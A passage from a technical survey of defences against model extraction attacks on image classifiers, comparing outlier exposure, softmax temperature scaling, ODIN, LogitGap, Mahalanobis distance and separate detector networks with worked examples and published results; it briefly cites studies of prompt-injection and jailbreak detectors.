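Extraction attackers do not have the victim's gradients, so they must use the clone's. The direction of each step also affects the victim's confidence. JBDA steps towards a border between classes, which fits the lower confidence that Kariyappa and Qureshi found on its queries. JBDA-TR steps towards another class, and repeated steps can carry an image over the border and well into that class. This may explain why Jiang and colleagues saw high confidence on some JBDA-TR queries to a digit classifier. They also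 saw high confidence on queries from CloudLeak, and they suggest raising the temperature to address the problem.

Changing the detector may not help much with such queries. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several detectors for CIFAR-10 classifiers. With every detector, images altered by a single gradient step scored closer to honest queries than images of butterflies or handwritten digits did. The AUROC remained high, however, so the detectors could still mostly separate the altered images from honest queries.

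### Outlier exposure

The main remedy in training is outlier exposure, which adds the missing term for unrelated images. Hendrycks and colleagues take a trained classifier $f$ and continue training it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x')\Big]$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on honest images. The second covers a collection of unrelated images, $D_{\text{out}}$, and is smallest when the network gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images. In the ten-class example, the second part is 2.3 when all probabilities are equal, 7.2 at a gap of 8 and 10.8 at a gap of 12. Each extra unit of gap on an unrelated image adds about 0.9 to the loss before weighting, while ordinary training does not penalise it.

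Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers with varied web pictures as outliers and tested them on other collections. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. When set to catch 95% of outliers, the detector flagged 9.5% of honest images, down from 34.9%. For a 100-class classifier, the AUROC rose from 73.1% to 87.9%, but the detector still flagged 38.5% of honest images at the same setting. About 50,000 outlier images were enough, so the method is cheap for a company that can retrain its model.

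Detection depends heavily on which outliers the classifier is trained on. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to in-distribution images, the classifier learned to recognise the noise and was no better at detecting anything else. The outliers also need to be varied, since a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

Hein and colleagues provide a clear test of a poor choice by training networks to be unconfident about noise. One version used noise images, and the other used noise altered to make the network as confident as possible at that stage of training. The table gives the average confidence of the resulting CIFAR-10 classifiers.

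| Images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Test images altered by gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

Training on noise solved the problem of detecting noise by confidence and, less predictably, most of the problem of detecting house numbers. It did not help detect CIFAR-100 photographs, the Knockoff Nets queries in Kariyappa and Qureshi's tests. Only training on altered noise had much effect on altered images, and even then confidence separated them from legitimate ones no better than guessing (51.2%).

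Xie and colleagues write that detection depends largely on how closely the outliers resemble the attack, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that outliers need not be close to the inputs the detector later receives. Their house-number classifier learned to detect emojis after training with photographs of natural scenes as outliers. Both can be right if the outliers are varied and the attack uses real pictures. For altered images, the evidence favours Xie and colleagues. Their digit classifier, trained with Japanese characters as outliers, had an AUROC of 91.8% against Knockoff Nets but only 58.7% against JBDA, which alters images.

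Xie and colleagues also show a graph in which honest and attack queries overlap heavily despite outlier exposure. The attack queries are handwritten digits from another collection, sent to a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier should be confident about such images, so the graph is weak evidence that outlier exposure fails on unrelated images.

Kariyappa and Qureshi's choices of outliers and attack data favoured their defence, because the two came from different collections but were the same general kind of picture. They trained their CIFAR-10 classifier with ImageNet photographs as outliers and attacked it with CIFAR-100 photographs. They trained their digit classifier with Japanese characters as outliers and attacked it with handwritten letters. A company can get the same advantage against photographs by using a broad web collection as outliers, since attackers draw on similar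 collections. It would have to add altered images to prepare for JBDA-TR.

Outlier exposure can also make the classifier slightly less accurate. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the victim was 80.8% accurate with outlier exposure and 83.3% accurate with their own defence, which leaves the victim unchanged. Most other comparisons show a loss of around half a percentage point.

### Softer labels for outliers

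Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that equal probabilities are the wrong target for outliers. Suppose a network classifies cats, dogs and trucks, and one outlier is a school bus. The bus looks more like a truck than a cat, but a target of one-third for each class discards that information, a problem they call over-softening.

Their method replaces the target with a flattened copy of the network's prediction, $\mathrm{softmax}(f(x')/T)$, where $f(x')$ now stands for the logits and $T$ is a learned number between 1 and 10. If the bus gets logits of 4 for truck, 1 for dog and 0 for cat, the prediction is 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. With $T = 4$, the target becomes 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20. The loss pulls the flattened copy towards equal probabilities and the prediction towards the flattened copy. An infinite $T$ would give ordinary outlier exposure.

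The gains over ordinary outlier exposure are mostly small. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on similar pictures, the AUROC rose from 94.8% to 95.6%. The largest gain, from 81.4% to 86.0%, was for a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on clearly different pictures. The theoretical support is also weak. The theorem about equal targets gives only an upper limit on the average difference in confidence between honest and unrelated inputs, and lowering that limit does not prove that the actual difference is smaller.

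The results for a 200-class ImageNet classifier raise a more basic doubt about outlier exposure.

| AUROC, ImageNet-200 | No outlier training | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar pictures | 83.3% | 84.5% | 85.6% |
| Clearly different pictures | 90.1% | 88.2% | 89.2% |

Training on outliers made detection slightly better for unrelated images that resembled the classifier's training data, but slightly worse for clearly different ones. The large improvements reported in 2018 were mainly on smaller images and may not carry over to the classifiers a company would sell today.

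AOE may also have a drawback that matters only for extraction. Ordinary outlier exposure flattens the victim's probabilities on unrelated pictures, which makes the answers less useful to copy even when the detector misses the query. AOE deliberately keeps the relation between the bus and the truck, so the answers may remain more useful to copy. Wan and colleagues evaluate AOE as an outlier detector, not as a defence against extraction, so the size of this drawback is unknown.

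### A reason to keep a network overconfident

A provider may have a privacy reason not to reduce overconfidence. In a model inversion attack, the attacker tries to reconstruct private training images, such as the face of someone a face classifier can identify. The attacker starts from computer-generated faces of other people and adjusts them to raise the classifier's confidence that they show the target. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found that three defences all made the classifier more confident about strangers' faces. Average confidence on these faces was 0.42 without a defence and between 0.60 and 0.90 with one. The attack's success rate fell from 86% to between 16% and 49%.

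The attack works by following rising confidence. If the classifier is already almost certain when the generated face still looks nothing like the target, its confidence can barely rise further and the attack stops early. Zhang, Lan and colleagues trained eight versions of each defence and found that, within each defence, higher confidence on strangers correlated with lower attack success (−0.91 to −0.96). They also changed confidence directly by adjusting the temperature. Lowering the defended networks' confidence on strangers from 0.90 to 0.37 raised the attack's success from under 30% to 84%, and sharpening an undefended network's outputs reduced the attack's success from 90% to 56%.

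One of the defences, negative label smoothing, can severely weaken a confidence threshold. It sets training targets above 1 for the correct class and below 0 for the others. At the threshold that accepts 95% of honest faces, 97.6% of strangers also passed, compared with 19.4% for the undefended network. Yet the AUROC was 93.7%, slightly better than without the defence. Both figures can be true only if roughly one honest face in twenty scores below almost all strangers, while the rest score above nearly all of them. To get a working detector, the company would have to double its false-positive rate, flagging 10% of honest faces instead of 5%. The two figures imply that this threshold would let through at most 29% of strangers.

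This conflict is less direct for a prediction service. Zhang, Lan and colleagues tested attackers who have the model's weights, which a service keeps private, although a good clone might serve as a substitute. Protection through overconfidence also seems fragile against an attacker with the weights, who could apply the higher temperature too.

A network can also resist inversion without being overconfident. Adding unrelated faces to the training of one defence cut its confidence on strangers' faces from 0.60 to 0.22 on one dataset, while the attack's success rate rose only from 49% to 52%. On a second dataset, however, the success rate rose from 19% to 36%. Mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images with labels blended to match, is a better candidate. On the first dataset, it reduced the attack's success rate from 86% to 11% and confidence on strangers' faces from 0.42 to 0.27,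 but lowered accuracy by 1.75 percentage points. A company would still have to measure the AUROC before relying on Mixup for a threshold, since blended labels may also lower confidence on images from honest users.

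## What softmax temperature changes and what it cannot

Raising the softmax temperature is probably the cheapest change a company can make to a confidence detector. It needs no retraining and never changes the predicted label. The service divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax and takes the largest probability as before:

$$S(x;T) = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq \hat y} e^{-g_j/T}}$$

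Here $\hat y$ is the winning class and $g_j$ is the gap between its logit and that of class $j$. At $T = 1$, the score is ordinary confidence. A higher temperature pulls the score towards $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, and a lower one pushes it towards 1. Changing $T$ moves every query's score, so the detector improves only if some honest and attack queries swap places in the ranking. Whether they can swap depends on the logits of the losing classes.

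### Equal runners-up: a different scale, the same errors

In the earlier ten-class example, all nine losing classes had the same logit, and the gap $g$ was 12 for the honest query and 8 for the unrelated query. The score is then $1/(1+9e^{-g/T})$, which increases with $g$ at every temperature $T$, so the honest query always ranks higher. The table also gives the threshold for a gap of 10.

| Temperature | Honest query (gap 12) | Unrelated query (gap 8) | Threshold for a gap of 10 |
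|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99994 | 0.99699 | 0.9996 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.575 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.232 |
| 1,000 | 0.10109 | 0.10072 | 0.10090 |

The four thresholds flag the same queries. A temperature of 4 makes the scores much easier to read, and they remain distinct when rounded to two decimals. At 1,000 the scores are compressed again, this time at the low end of the scale, and both queries round to 0.10.

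The threshold has to change with the temperature. A threshold of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about 3 at $T = 1$ but 12.2 at $T = 4$. If the gaps for honest queries have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1, a company that raised the temperature to 4 but kept the threshold at 0.7 would flag 57% of its honest queries.

A classifier with two classes has only one losing class, so temperature cannot change how it ranks inputs by confidence. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested classifiers that screen text for prompt injection, which means instructions planted in the text to hijack a language model. For two of these classifiers, they chose the temperature that made the probabilities fit the validation data best. The temperatures were 2.02 and 1.82, so both classifiers had been overconfident. The calibration error, which measures how far confidence departs from actual accuracy, fell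 from about 1.1% to 0.5%. The two classifiers wrongly flagged 38.3% and 47.0% of 1,472 harmless prompts about security and similar topics before the correction, and exactly the same shares after it.

That result was certain in advance, because Shire and Kim used a threshold of 0.5, which is a gap of zero at any temperature. Their sweep over all thresholds is more informative. They found none that kept the F1 score (a combination of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct) at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of the harmless prompts taken from public collections. The lowest rates of flagging harmless prompts they could reach averaged 22.6% and 27.7%. In a two-class problem, changing the temperature only relabels the thresholds, so the sweep rules out every temperature too. The errors were also far from borderline. In one training run, 32% of the harmless prompts had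 an attack probability of at least 0.9.

### Unequal runners-up: the order can change

With three or more classes the losing logits can differ, and temperature then decides how much each of them counts.

At low temperatures only the runner-up matters. Write $g_{(2)}$ for the gap between the top two logits. The sum in the denominator is at least $e^{-g_{(2)}/T}$ and at most $K-1$ times that, so

$$g_{(2)} - T\ln(K-1) \;\le\; -T \ln \sum_{j\neq \hat y} e^{-g_j/T} \;\le\; g_{(2)}$$

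The middle quantity ranks queries in the same order as the score. As $T$ approaches zero, it converges to $g_{(2)}$, the gap between a query's top two logits, so in the limit the detector ranks queries by that gap.

At high temperatures each exponential is close to $1 - g_j/T$. Adding them up, with the winner's own term included, gives

$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{T}\right)$$

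where $\bar z$ is the mean of all the logits. The ranking now follows the largest logit minus the mean, and the runner-up counts no more than any other class.

Suppose a classifier has the classes dog, cat, car and truck. An ordinary dog photograph gets a high logit for dog and a fairly high one for cat. An unrelated picture gets a moderate logit for dog and zero for the other classes. The last row shows a dog photograph that an attacker has altered to bring it close to the boundary between dog and cat.

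| Image | Logits | Top-two gap | Largest minus mean | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 10, 6, 0, 0 | 4 | 6 | 0.982 | 0.416 |
| Unrelated picture | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 4.5 | 0.993 | 0.378 |
| Altered dog photograph | 10, 9, 0, 0 | 1 | 5.25 | 0.731 | 0.379 |

At $T = 1$ the unrelated picture scores higher than the honest user's dog picture, so any threshold that flags the unrelated picture also flags the dog. The order reverses at a temperature of about 2, and at $T = 10$ the dog scores higher. As the temperature rises, the largest probability falls faster when the remaining values are close together. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) analyses this effect for prompts that try to get round a language model's safety training.

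The reversal helps when honest images have one or two plausible alternative classes and many very unlikely ones, while unrelated images give the losing classes similar logits. It makes detection worse when attack queries sit between two classes. Suppose the logits 6, 0, 0, 0 came from an honest photograph instead. At $T = 1$ the altered dog scores 0.731 against the photograph's 0.993 and is easy to detect, but at $T = 10$ it scores slightly higher than the photograph. JBDA moves its queries towards class borders, so a high temperature could plausibly make some of them harder to detect. Which effect is larger has to be measured for each classifier and attack.

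### ODIN: high temperature and a small change to the input

High temperatures became popular in outlier detection through ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, built for ordinary trained classifiers. ODIN scores a query in three steps. It computes the score at a high temperature, usually 1,000. It then shifts every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises this score:

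$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

Finally, it runs the altered image through the network and compares the new score with the threshold. The alteration is the reverse of an adversarial example because it makes the network more confident in its answer. For a small step $\varepsilon$, the logarithm of the score rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Liang, Li and Srikant found that this sum tends to be larger for in-distribution images than for most unrelated ones, so their scores tend to rise more. Every query requires a gradient computation and a second run of the network.

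The table gives the detection rate for DenseNet, a type of network, at the threshold that flags 5% of honest images. The unrelated images came from two collections, Tiny ImageNet (small photographs) and LSUN (scenes).

| Unrelated images | CIFAR-10: confidence | CIFAR-10: ODIN | CIFAR-100: confidence | CIFAR-100: ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 65.3% | 95.7% | 32.2% | 73.1% |
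| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 59.2% | 92.5% | 17.8% | 43.0% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 60.7% | 88.6% | 30.6% | 81.4% |
| LSUN scenes, shrunk | 66.4% | 96.2% | 16.7% | 42.0% |

These gains were very large for 2017, but uneven. With the CIFAR-100 classifier, ODIN still missed all of the Gaussian noise at this threshold. A different network, Wide ResNet, gained much less. Its detection rate on cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures rose from 61.1% to 76.6%, according to the paper's first version, *Principled Detection of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2017).

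Most of the published figures reflect both the temperature and the change to the input. The first version has two that reflect temperature alone, because the best $\varepsilon$ for cropped LSUN scenes was zero for both CIFAR-10 networks. On these images, temperature raised the detection rate from 60.7% to 91.3% for DenseNet and from 65.0% to 78.2% for Wide ResNet. Temperature can therefore improve detection substantially by itself, at least on this set of images, where changing the input did not help.

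Liang, Li and Srikant explain the gain by carrying the high-temperature approximation one step further. Let $U_1$ be the average gap between the winning logit and the others, and $U_2$ the average squared gap. The score then rises and falls with

$$U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}$$

Honest images usually have a larger $U_1$, which helps the detector. But among images with the same $U_1$, honest ones tend to have a larger $U_2$, which lowers their scores. The paper's example is a dog from CIFAR-10, whose cat logit is close behind its dog logit, while its car and truck logits are far below. A higher temperature shrinks the unhelpful second term. For the dog photograph and unrelated picture above, $U_1$ is 8 and 6, and $U_2$ is 72 and 36. The expression comes to 4.4 and 4.2 at $T = 10$, and to 7.6 and 5.8 at $T = 100$. Little of the second term is left at $T = 100$, which fits the paper's finding that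 detection stops improving above a temperature of about 100.

The first version also had a theorem that a sufficiently high temperature does not increase the detection error. The proof needs a strong assumption, that the runner-up's lead over the average losing logit is larger on every honest image than on every unrelated one, by more than $2\ln(K-1)$, or 4.4 for ten classes. If that were true, the company could detect unrelated images perfectly from this lead alone, without adjusting the temperature. Liang, Li and Srikant point out that the theorem shows only that performance does not get worse. The final version has a more modest result, that the detection error settles at a constant as $T$ grows.

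### What later work found

Since 2017 the case for a very high temperature has weakened. Liang, Hou and colleagues compared ODIN with plain confidence and with their own score, LogitGap, in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). LogitGap is the average gap between the largest logit and the others. This is the same as ODIN's $U_1$, so it ranks queries as an infinite temperature would. In practice they average over only the highest logits, because the lowest ones add noise. The table gives AUROCs for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

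| Unrelated images | Confidence | ODIN | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 82.2% | 88.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 88.9% | 83.6% | 89.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 92.6% | 95.2% | 93.4% |
| House numbers | 91.5% | 84.6% | 92.1% |
| Textures | 89.9% | 86.9% | 90.7% |
| Places | 88.9% | 85.1% | 89.7% |

ODIN beat plain confidence only on handwritten digits, while LogitGap beat it everywhere, but by less than one percentage point on average. The gain was about two points when CLIP, a network that matches images to text descriptions, had to choose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The choice of score matters much less once the network has had suitable training. With outlier exposure, the training that Kariyappa and Qureshi's detector uses, switching the CIFAR-10 classifier from confidence to LogitGap raised the average AUROC only from 95.9% to 96.1%.

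The ranking hardly changes because honest images tend to have both a larger average gap and higher ordinary confidence. On average, the winning logit exceeded the mean of the others by 9.1 on CIFAR-10 images, 7.3 on CIFAR-100 images and 4.7 on house numbers. Computing the average gap directly, instead of using a temperature of 1,000, keeps the scores from crowding together near $1/K$.

Liang, Hou and colleagues also state a theorem that LogitGap, averaged over all the logits, is never worse than softmax confidence at temperatures above $2(K-1)$. The theorem is false in general, though their experimental results do not depend on it. Suppose there are three classes, and the logits are 1, 0 and 0 for every honest image and 1, 0.5 and −0.5 for every unrelated one. The average gap is 1 for both kinds of image, so LogitGap cannot separate them. Softmax confidence is slightly higher for the honest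 images at every finite temperature, so it separates them perfectly.

Other recent papers report very different best temperatures. *Solution for OOD-CV Workshop SSB Challenge 2024 (Open-Set Recognition Track)* (2024) reports 1.1, which is almost no scaling. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that 0.01 worked best with CLIP and that detection got worse at higher or lower values. These numbers are hard to compare because the effect of temperature depends on the size of the logits. Multiplying every logit and $T$ by 100 leaves the softmax output unchanged. CLIP's raw scores are similarities between −1 and 1, typically around 0.3 for a matching description and 0.1 for a wrong one. Dividing that difference of 0.2 by 0.01 gives a gap of 20, while dividing the CIFAR-10 classifier's average gap of 9.1 by ODIN's 1,000 gives 0.009. The preferred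 settings are at opposite extremes even after allowing for scale, so a company should not copy a temperature from a paper about a different network.

Some methods give each input its own temperature. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) contrasts ODIN's fixed temperature with Adaptive Temperature Scaling, which computes one for each image from signals in the network's intermediate layers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024), a small extra layer computes the temperature and is trained with the rest of the classifier, without separate tuning data. Unlike a fixed temperature, these methods can change how queries rank by confidence even when there are only two classes. If a query with a gap of 12 gets a temperature of 4 and one with a gap of 8 gets a temperature of 2, their scaled gaps are 3 and 4, and the order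 reverses. Any improvement comes from the additional information in the inner layers.

### AMAO: temperature against extraction queries

In AMAO, Jiang and colleagues raise the temperature to deal with the high confidence that some JBDA-TR and CloudLeak queries receive.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with LeNet-5, a small network, trained on MNIST handwritten digits. Their graphs show what share of honest, JBDA-TR and Knockoff Nets queries fall at or below each score, with and without temperature scaling. With scaling, the attack queries cluster at lower scores, and they conclude that these queries are easier to distinguish. The shift is weak evidence by itself, since a higher temperature lowers the honest scores too. With ten classes, scaling can change how queries rank by score, but the graphs would show this only if they revealed a separation between honest and attack queries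 that no threshold could achieve at $T = 1$.

The main experiments cover four classifiers, for digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class part of ImageNet. Jiang and colleagues tuned the temperature and threshold on JBDA-TR, then used the same settings against all three attacks. AMAO had higher accuracy and F1 scores than plain confidence against each attack, which they attribute to reduced overconfidence. The settings therefore worked on both altered images and the unaltered ones that Knockoff Nets uses.

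The comparison does not show that temperature caused the difference. Jiang and colleagues describe how they tuned AMAO's threshold, but not how they set the threshold for plain confidence or whether the baseline classifier had outlier exposure. Accuracy and F1 both depend on the threshold, so a detector with a well-tuned threshold can score higher than one with a badly tuned threshold, even if both rank every query identically.

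A coarse search could produce the same advantage even with equal effort on both sides. Suppose the company in the ten-class example wants to flag gaps below 10 and tries thresholds in steps of 0.01. At $T = 1$, a threshold of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of only 6.8, and the next step, 1.00, flags everything. At $T = 4$, thresholds of 0.57 and 0.58 correspond to gaps of 9.9 and 10.1. A temperature of 4 would look much better in this search, but only because the search includes thresholds close to the right one. That still helps a company that sets thresholds by hand, but computing the log-odds or taking a percentile of honest scores would work just as well.

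The AUROC distinguishes the two explanations because it doesn't depend on a threshold. A company can store the logits of its validation queries and compute the AUROC at temperatures such as 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. It can also compute the AUROC for the gap between the top two logits, which covers very low temperatures, and for the largest logit minus the mean, which covers very high ones. None of this requires running the network again. If the AUROC barely changes, temperature only rescales the scores for that classifier. The validation set needs to be reasonably large. With 100 attack queries, a measured detection rate of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so small differences between temperatures may be noise. Checking each attack separately also helps, since a temperature that improves detection of unrelated photographs may worsen detection of queries near a class border.

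### Separate temperatures for detection, calibration and distillation

Temperature has three uses in this field, and the best value for one is generally wrong for the others. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) traces its use from knowledge distillation in 2015 to calibration in 2017 and then to ODIN.

In distillation, a high temperature makes the teacher's small probabilities large enough for the student to learn from. In calibration, the developer wants accurate probabilities, so that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. The usual method picks the $T$ that minimises the average of $-\log p$ for the correct class on labelled honest data. It doesn't use unrelated images, so there is no reason to expect the chosen $T$ to be good for detecting them. Shire and Kim's values near 2 are typical of a moderate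 correction, whereas ODIN's 1,000 would make any calibrated probability useless.

A company can serve both aims by computing the detection score from the logits at one temperature, keeping that score private, and sending the customer probabilities computed at another. The label is the same at both temperatures. Liang, Li and Srikant make this point in the first version of their paper, where an image that passes the detector goes through the classifier again without scaling or alteration. AMAO also separates the two, since its formula for selecting which answers to falsify uses ordinary probabilities.

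Releasing the high-temperature probabilities would be a mistake. The honest query with a gap of 12 would have a reported confidence of only 0.69 at $T = 4$, although the classifier may be right about such queries nearly every time. Releasing these probabilities could also help someone copy the model. At $T = 1$, each losing class in that example has a probability of about 0.000006, which a service that rounds to two decimals reports as zero. At $T = 4$, each has a probability of 0.034, reported as 0.03. In a real classifier the losing logits differ, so the rounded probabilities would then reveal some of the differences that distillation relies on.

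If the service returns unrounded probabilities, the released temperature makes almost no difference to an attacker. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is the difference between their logits divided by the released temperature. An attacker can therefore soften or sharpen a true answer and calculate how it would score at whatever temperature the detector uses.

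## Testing detectors against extraction attacks

Most of the detection rates given so far come from general research on outliers, where one image collection stands in for an attacker's queries. Atli and colleagues tested detectors against Knockoff Nets itself, on the five victim models they had already cloned. On four of the five, a confidence threshold that flagged 5% of honest queries missed most of the attack queries. Other detectors did better on some victims, but all of them take more resources to run or to build, and published comparisons between them are often made on unequal terms.

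### Five victims and four detectors

Each victim was a ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network. Atli and colleagues used the victim's own test images as honest queries and, as attack queries, 10,000 ImageNet photographs in one test and 20,000 OpenImages photographs in a second. They tested four detectors. Plain confidence and ODIN both use the victim's probabilities, but ODIN also applies a high temperature and slightly changes the input. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a query lies from the nearest class in the victim's internal features. The fourth detector is a separate network trained to tell the victim's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs.

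The table gives detection rates for the first three at the threshold that flags 5% of honest images. The first figure in each cell is for ImageNet queries and the second for OpenImages.

| Victim's task | Confidence | ODIN | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| General objects (Caltech) | 13% / 11% | 11% / 11% | 5% / 6% |
| Bird species | 39% / 37% | 43% / 44% | 12% / 14% |
| Retina images | 5% / 4% | 49% / 44% | 99% / 99% |
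| Traffic signs | 77% / 76% | 94% / 93% | 89% / 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% / 33% | 60% / 62% | 91% / 95% |

A detection rate of 33% does little to stop an attack. If an attacker sends 100,000 photographs to the CIFAR-10 classifier, the classifier answers about 67,000 of them normally, which is more than the 60,000 queries that Orekondy and colleagues used for their attacks. Only the traffic-sign classifier had a confidence score that detected most of the queries.

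No score was best for every victim, so a company has to test the candidates on its own classifier. ODIN did best on birds and traffic signs, and Mahalanobis distance did best on retina images and CIFAR-10. ODIN clearly beat confidence on CIFAR-10, but it was usually worse than confidence in the later comparison by Liang, Hou and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that Atli and colleagues report ODIN and Mahalanobis distance at their best settings, which a company without samples of the attack might not find.

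All the detectors failed on Caltech, the victim that shares many of its labels with ImageNet.

### Why feature distance caught the retina queries

On retina images, the confidence-based detector did no better than guessing. When set to flag 5% of honest queries, it flagged 5% of attack queries, and at 1% it flagged 1%. The classifier grades eye disease on a five-step scale and is right only 71.1% of the time, so it is probably unsure about many honest images too, which would keep an unrelated image, such as a photograph of a dog, from standing out.

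Mahalanobis distance looks at an earlier stage of the computation. Let $h(x)$ be the list of features that the network computes for image $x$, $\mu_c$ the average of this list over the training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary within a class. In its usual form, the score is

$$M(x) = \min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

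The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which honest images vary a lot. A query with a large $M(x)$ is far from every class.

A ResNet-34 has 512 features just before its last layer, which in the retina victim reduces them to five logits. Very different features can therefore produce the same logits. Suppose a network has two features, and the logits depend only on the first. Honest images of one class have a first feature near 2 and a second near 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. A dog photograph with features 2 and 9 gets the same logits, and so the same confidence, as a typical honest image, but it lies nine standard deviations from the class mean. Retina images and ordinary photographs could likewise be separated by the retina network's features but not by its confidence.

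The same score caught only 12% of the queries to the bird classifier, probably in part because there were few training images for estimating each class. Detection was 99% for the retina victim, which had about 17,000 training images per class, 91% for CIFAR-10 (5,000 per class) and 89% for traffic signs (about 900). It was only 5% for Caltech (about 93) and 12% for birds (about 30). Five victims are too few to rule out other explanations, such as Caltech's shared labels, but a company with few images per class should be wary of feature distance.

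The score takes little extra compute because the victim model already computes the features. The company has to store the class averages and the covariance matrix. It also needs access to the network's inner layers, which it may not have if it bought the model from someone else.

### A separate classifier in front of the victim

Atli and colleagues' own network had the most consistent results. They took a ResNet-101 already trained on ImageNet, left its weights unchanged, and replaced the last layer with a logistic regression that outputs "honest" or "attack". It detected 99% of the ImageNet queries sent to the retina and traffic-sign victim models (with 1% false positives), 96% of those sent to the CIFAR-10 model (4%), and 93% of those sent to the bird model (7%). The figures were the same for OpenImages queries, although the detector was not trained on any images from that collection.

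The detector failed on Caltech, catching 63% of the attacker's ImageNet queries while flagging 44% of legitimate queries. Using the model's plain confidence instead caught 87% at the same false-positive rate, but no service could reasonably flag so many customers.

The company can compute the ResNet-101 features once and then train the logistic regression on an ordinary processor in minutes. Running the detector takes more compute, because every query passes through a second network with three times as many layers as the victim model. The detector leaves the victim model unchanged and classifies each query separately, so spreading queries over many accounts does not help an attacker.

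Two features of the test may have made detection easier. First, OpenImages and ImageNet are both collections of general photographs, so the second test used a new source of images but the same kind of attack. Atli and colleagues did not try JBDA or generated images. Second, they enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures and traffic signs from 32 by 32 pixels, which blurs them. The detector may partly have learned to recognise this blur, which an attacker could copy by shrinking and enlarging the queries.

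### Reconstruction and disagreement

Xie and colleagues tested all three kinds of attack against a CIFAR-10 classifier, comparing their detector, SAME, with outlier exposure and with an ensemble.

SAME begins with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild an image after part of it has been hidden. It learns only from the victim's training images, so it tends to rebuild unrelated images badly. JBDA queries are a difficulty, because they are real images with small alterations and the autoencoder rebuilds them almost as well as honest ones. Xie and colleagues therefore add an auxiliary classifier, which learns to give the victim's answers when it sees the rebuilt images. On a JBDA query, the victim's answer to the altered image and the auxiliary classifier's answer to the rebuilt one tend to differ. The score combines both signals:

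$$S(x) = \alpha\,\|x-\hat x\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|F_V(x)-F_{\text{aux}}(\hat x)\|^2$$

Here $\hat x$ is the rebuilt image, $F_V$ and $F_{\text{aux}}$ are the outputs of the victim and the auxiliary classifier, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

The ensemble is EDM, short for Ensemble of Diverse Models, by Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi. It replaces the victim model with several networks trained to agree on in-distribution images and disagree on a sample of outliers. According to *Isolation and Induction* (2023), EDM is meant to make the answers to unrelated queries inconsistent, so that they are hard to copy. EDM has no detection score, and Xie and colleagues constructed one from how much the networks disagree. They therefore tested EDM on a task it was not designed for.

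The table gives the AUROC for 6,000 attack queries and, in brackets, the share of honest queries flagged when the detector catches 95% of the attack queries.

| Attack | Outlier exposure | EDM | SAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | 77.4% (61%) | 71.7% (73%) | 84.0% (44%) |
| JBDA | 74.5% (64%) | 73.6% (71%) | 80.9% (57%) |
| Data-free extraction | 74.0% (44%) | 80.4% (50%) | 97.6% (13%) |

The paper's text reports that SAME has an AUROC of 92.5% against Knockoff Nets and 100% against data-free extraction, but its table has the lower figures above. The table is more likely to be right, because its results for 10,000 queries (83.8% and 98.2%) are almost the same as those lower figures.

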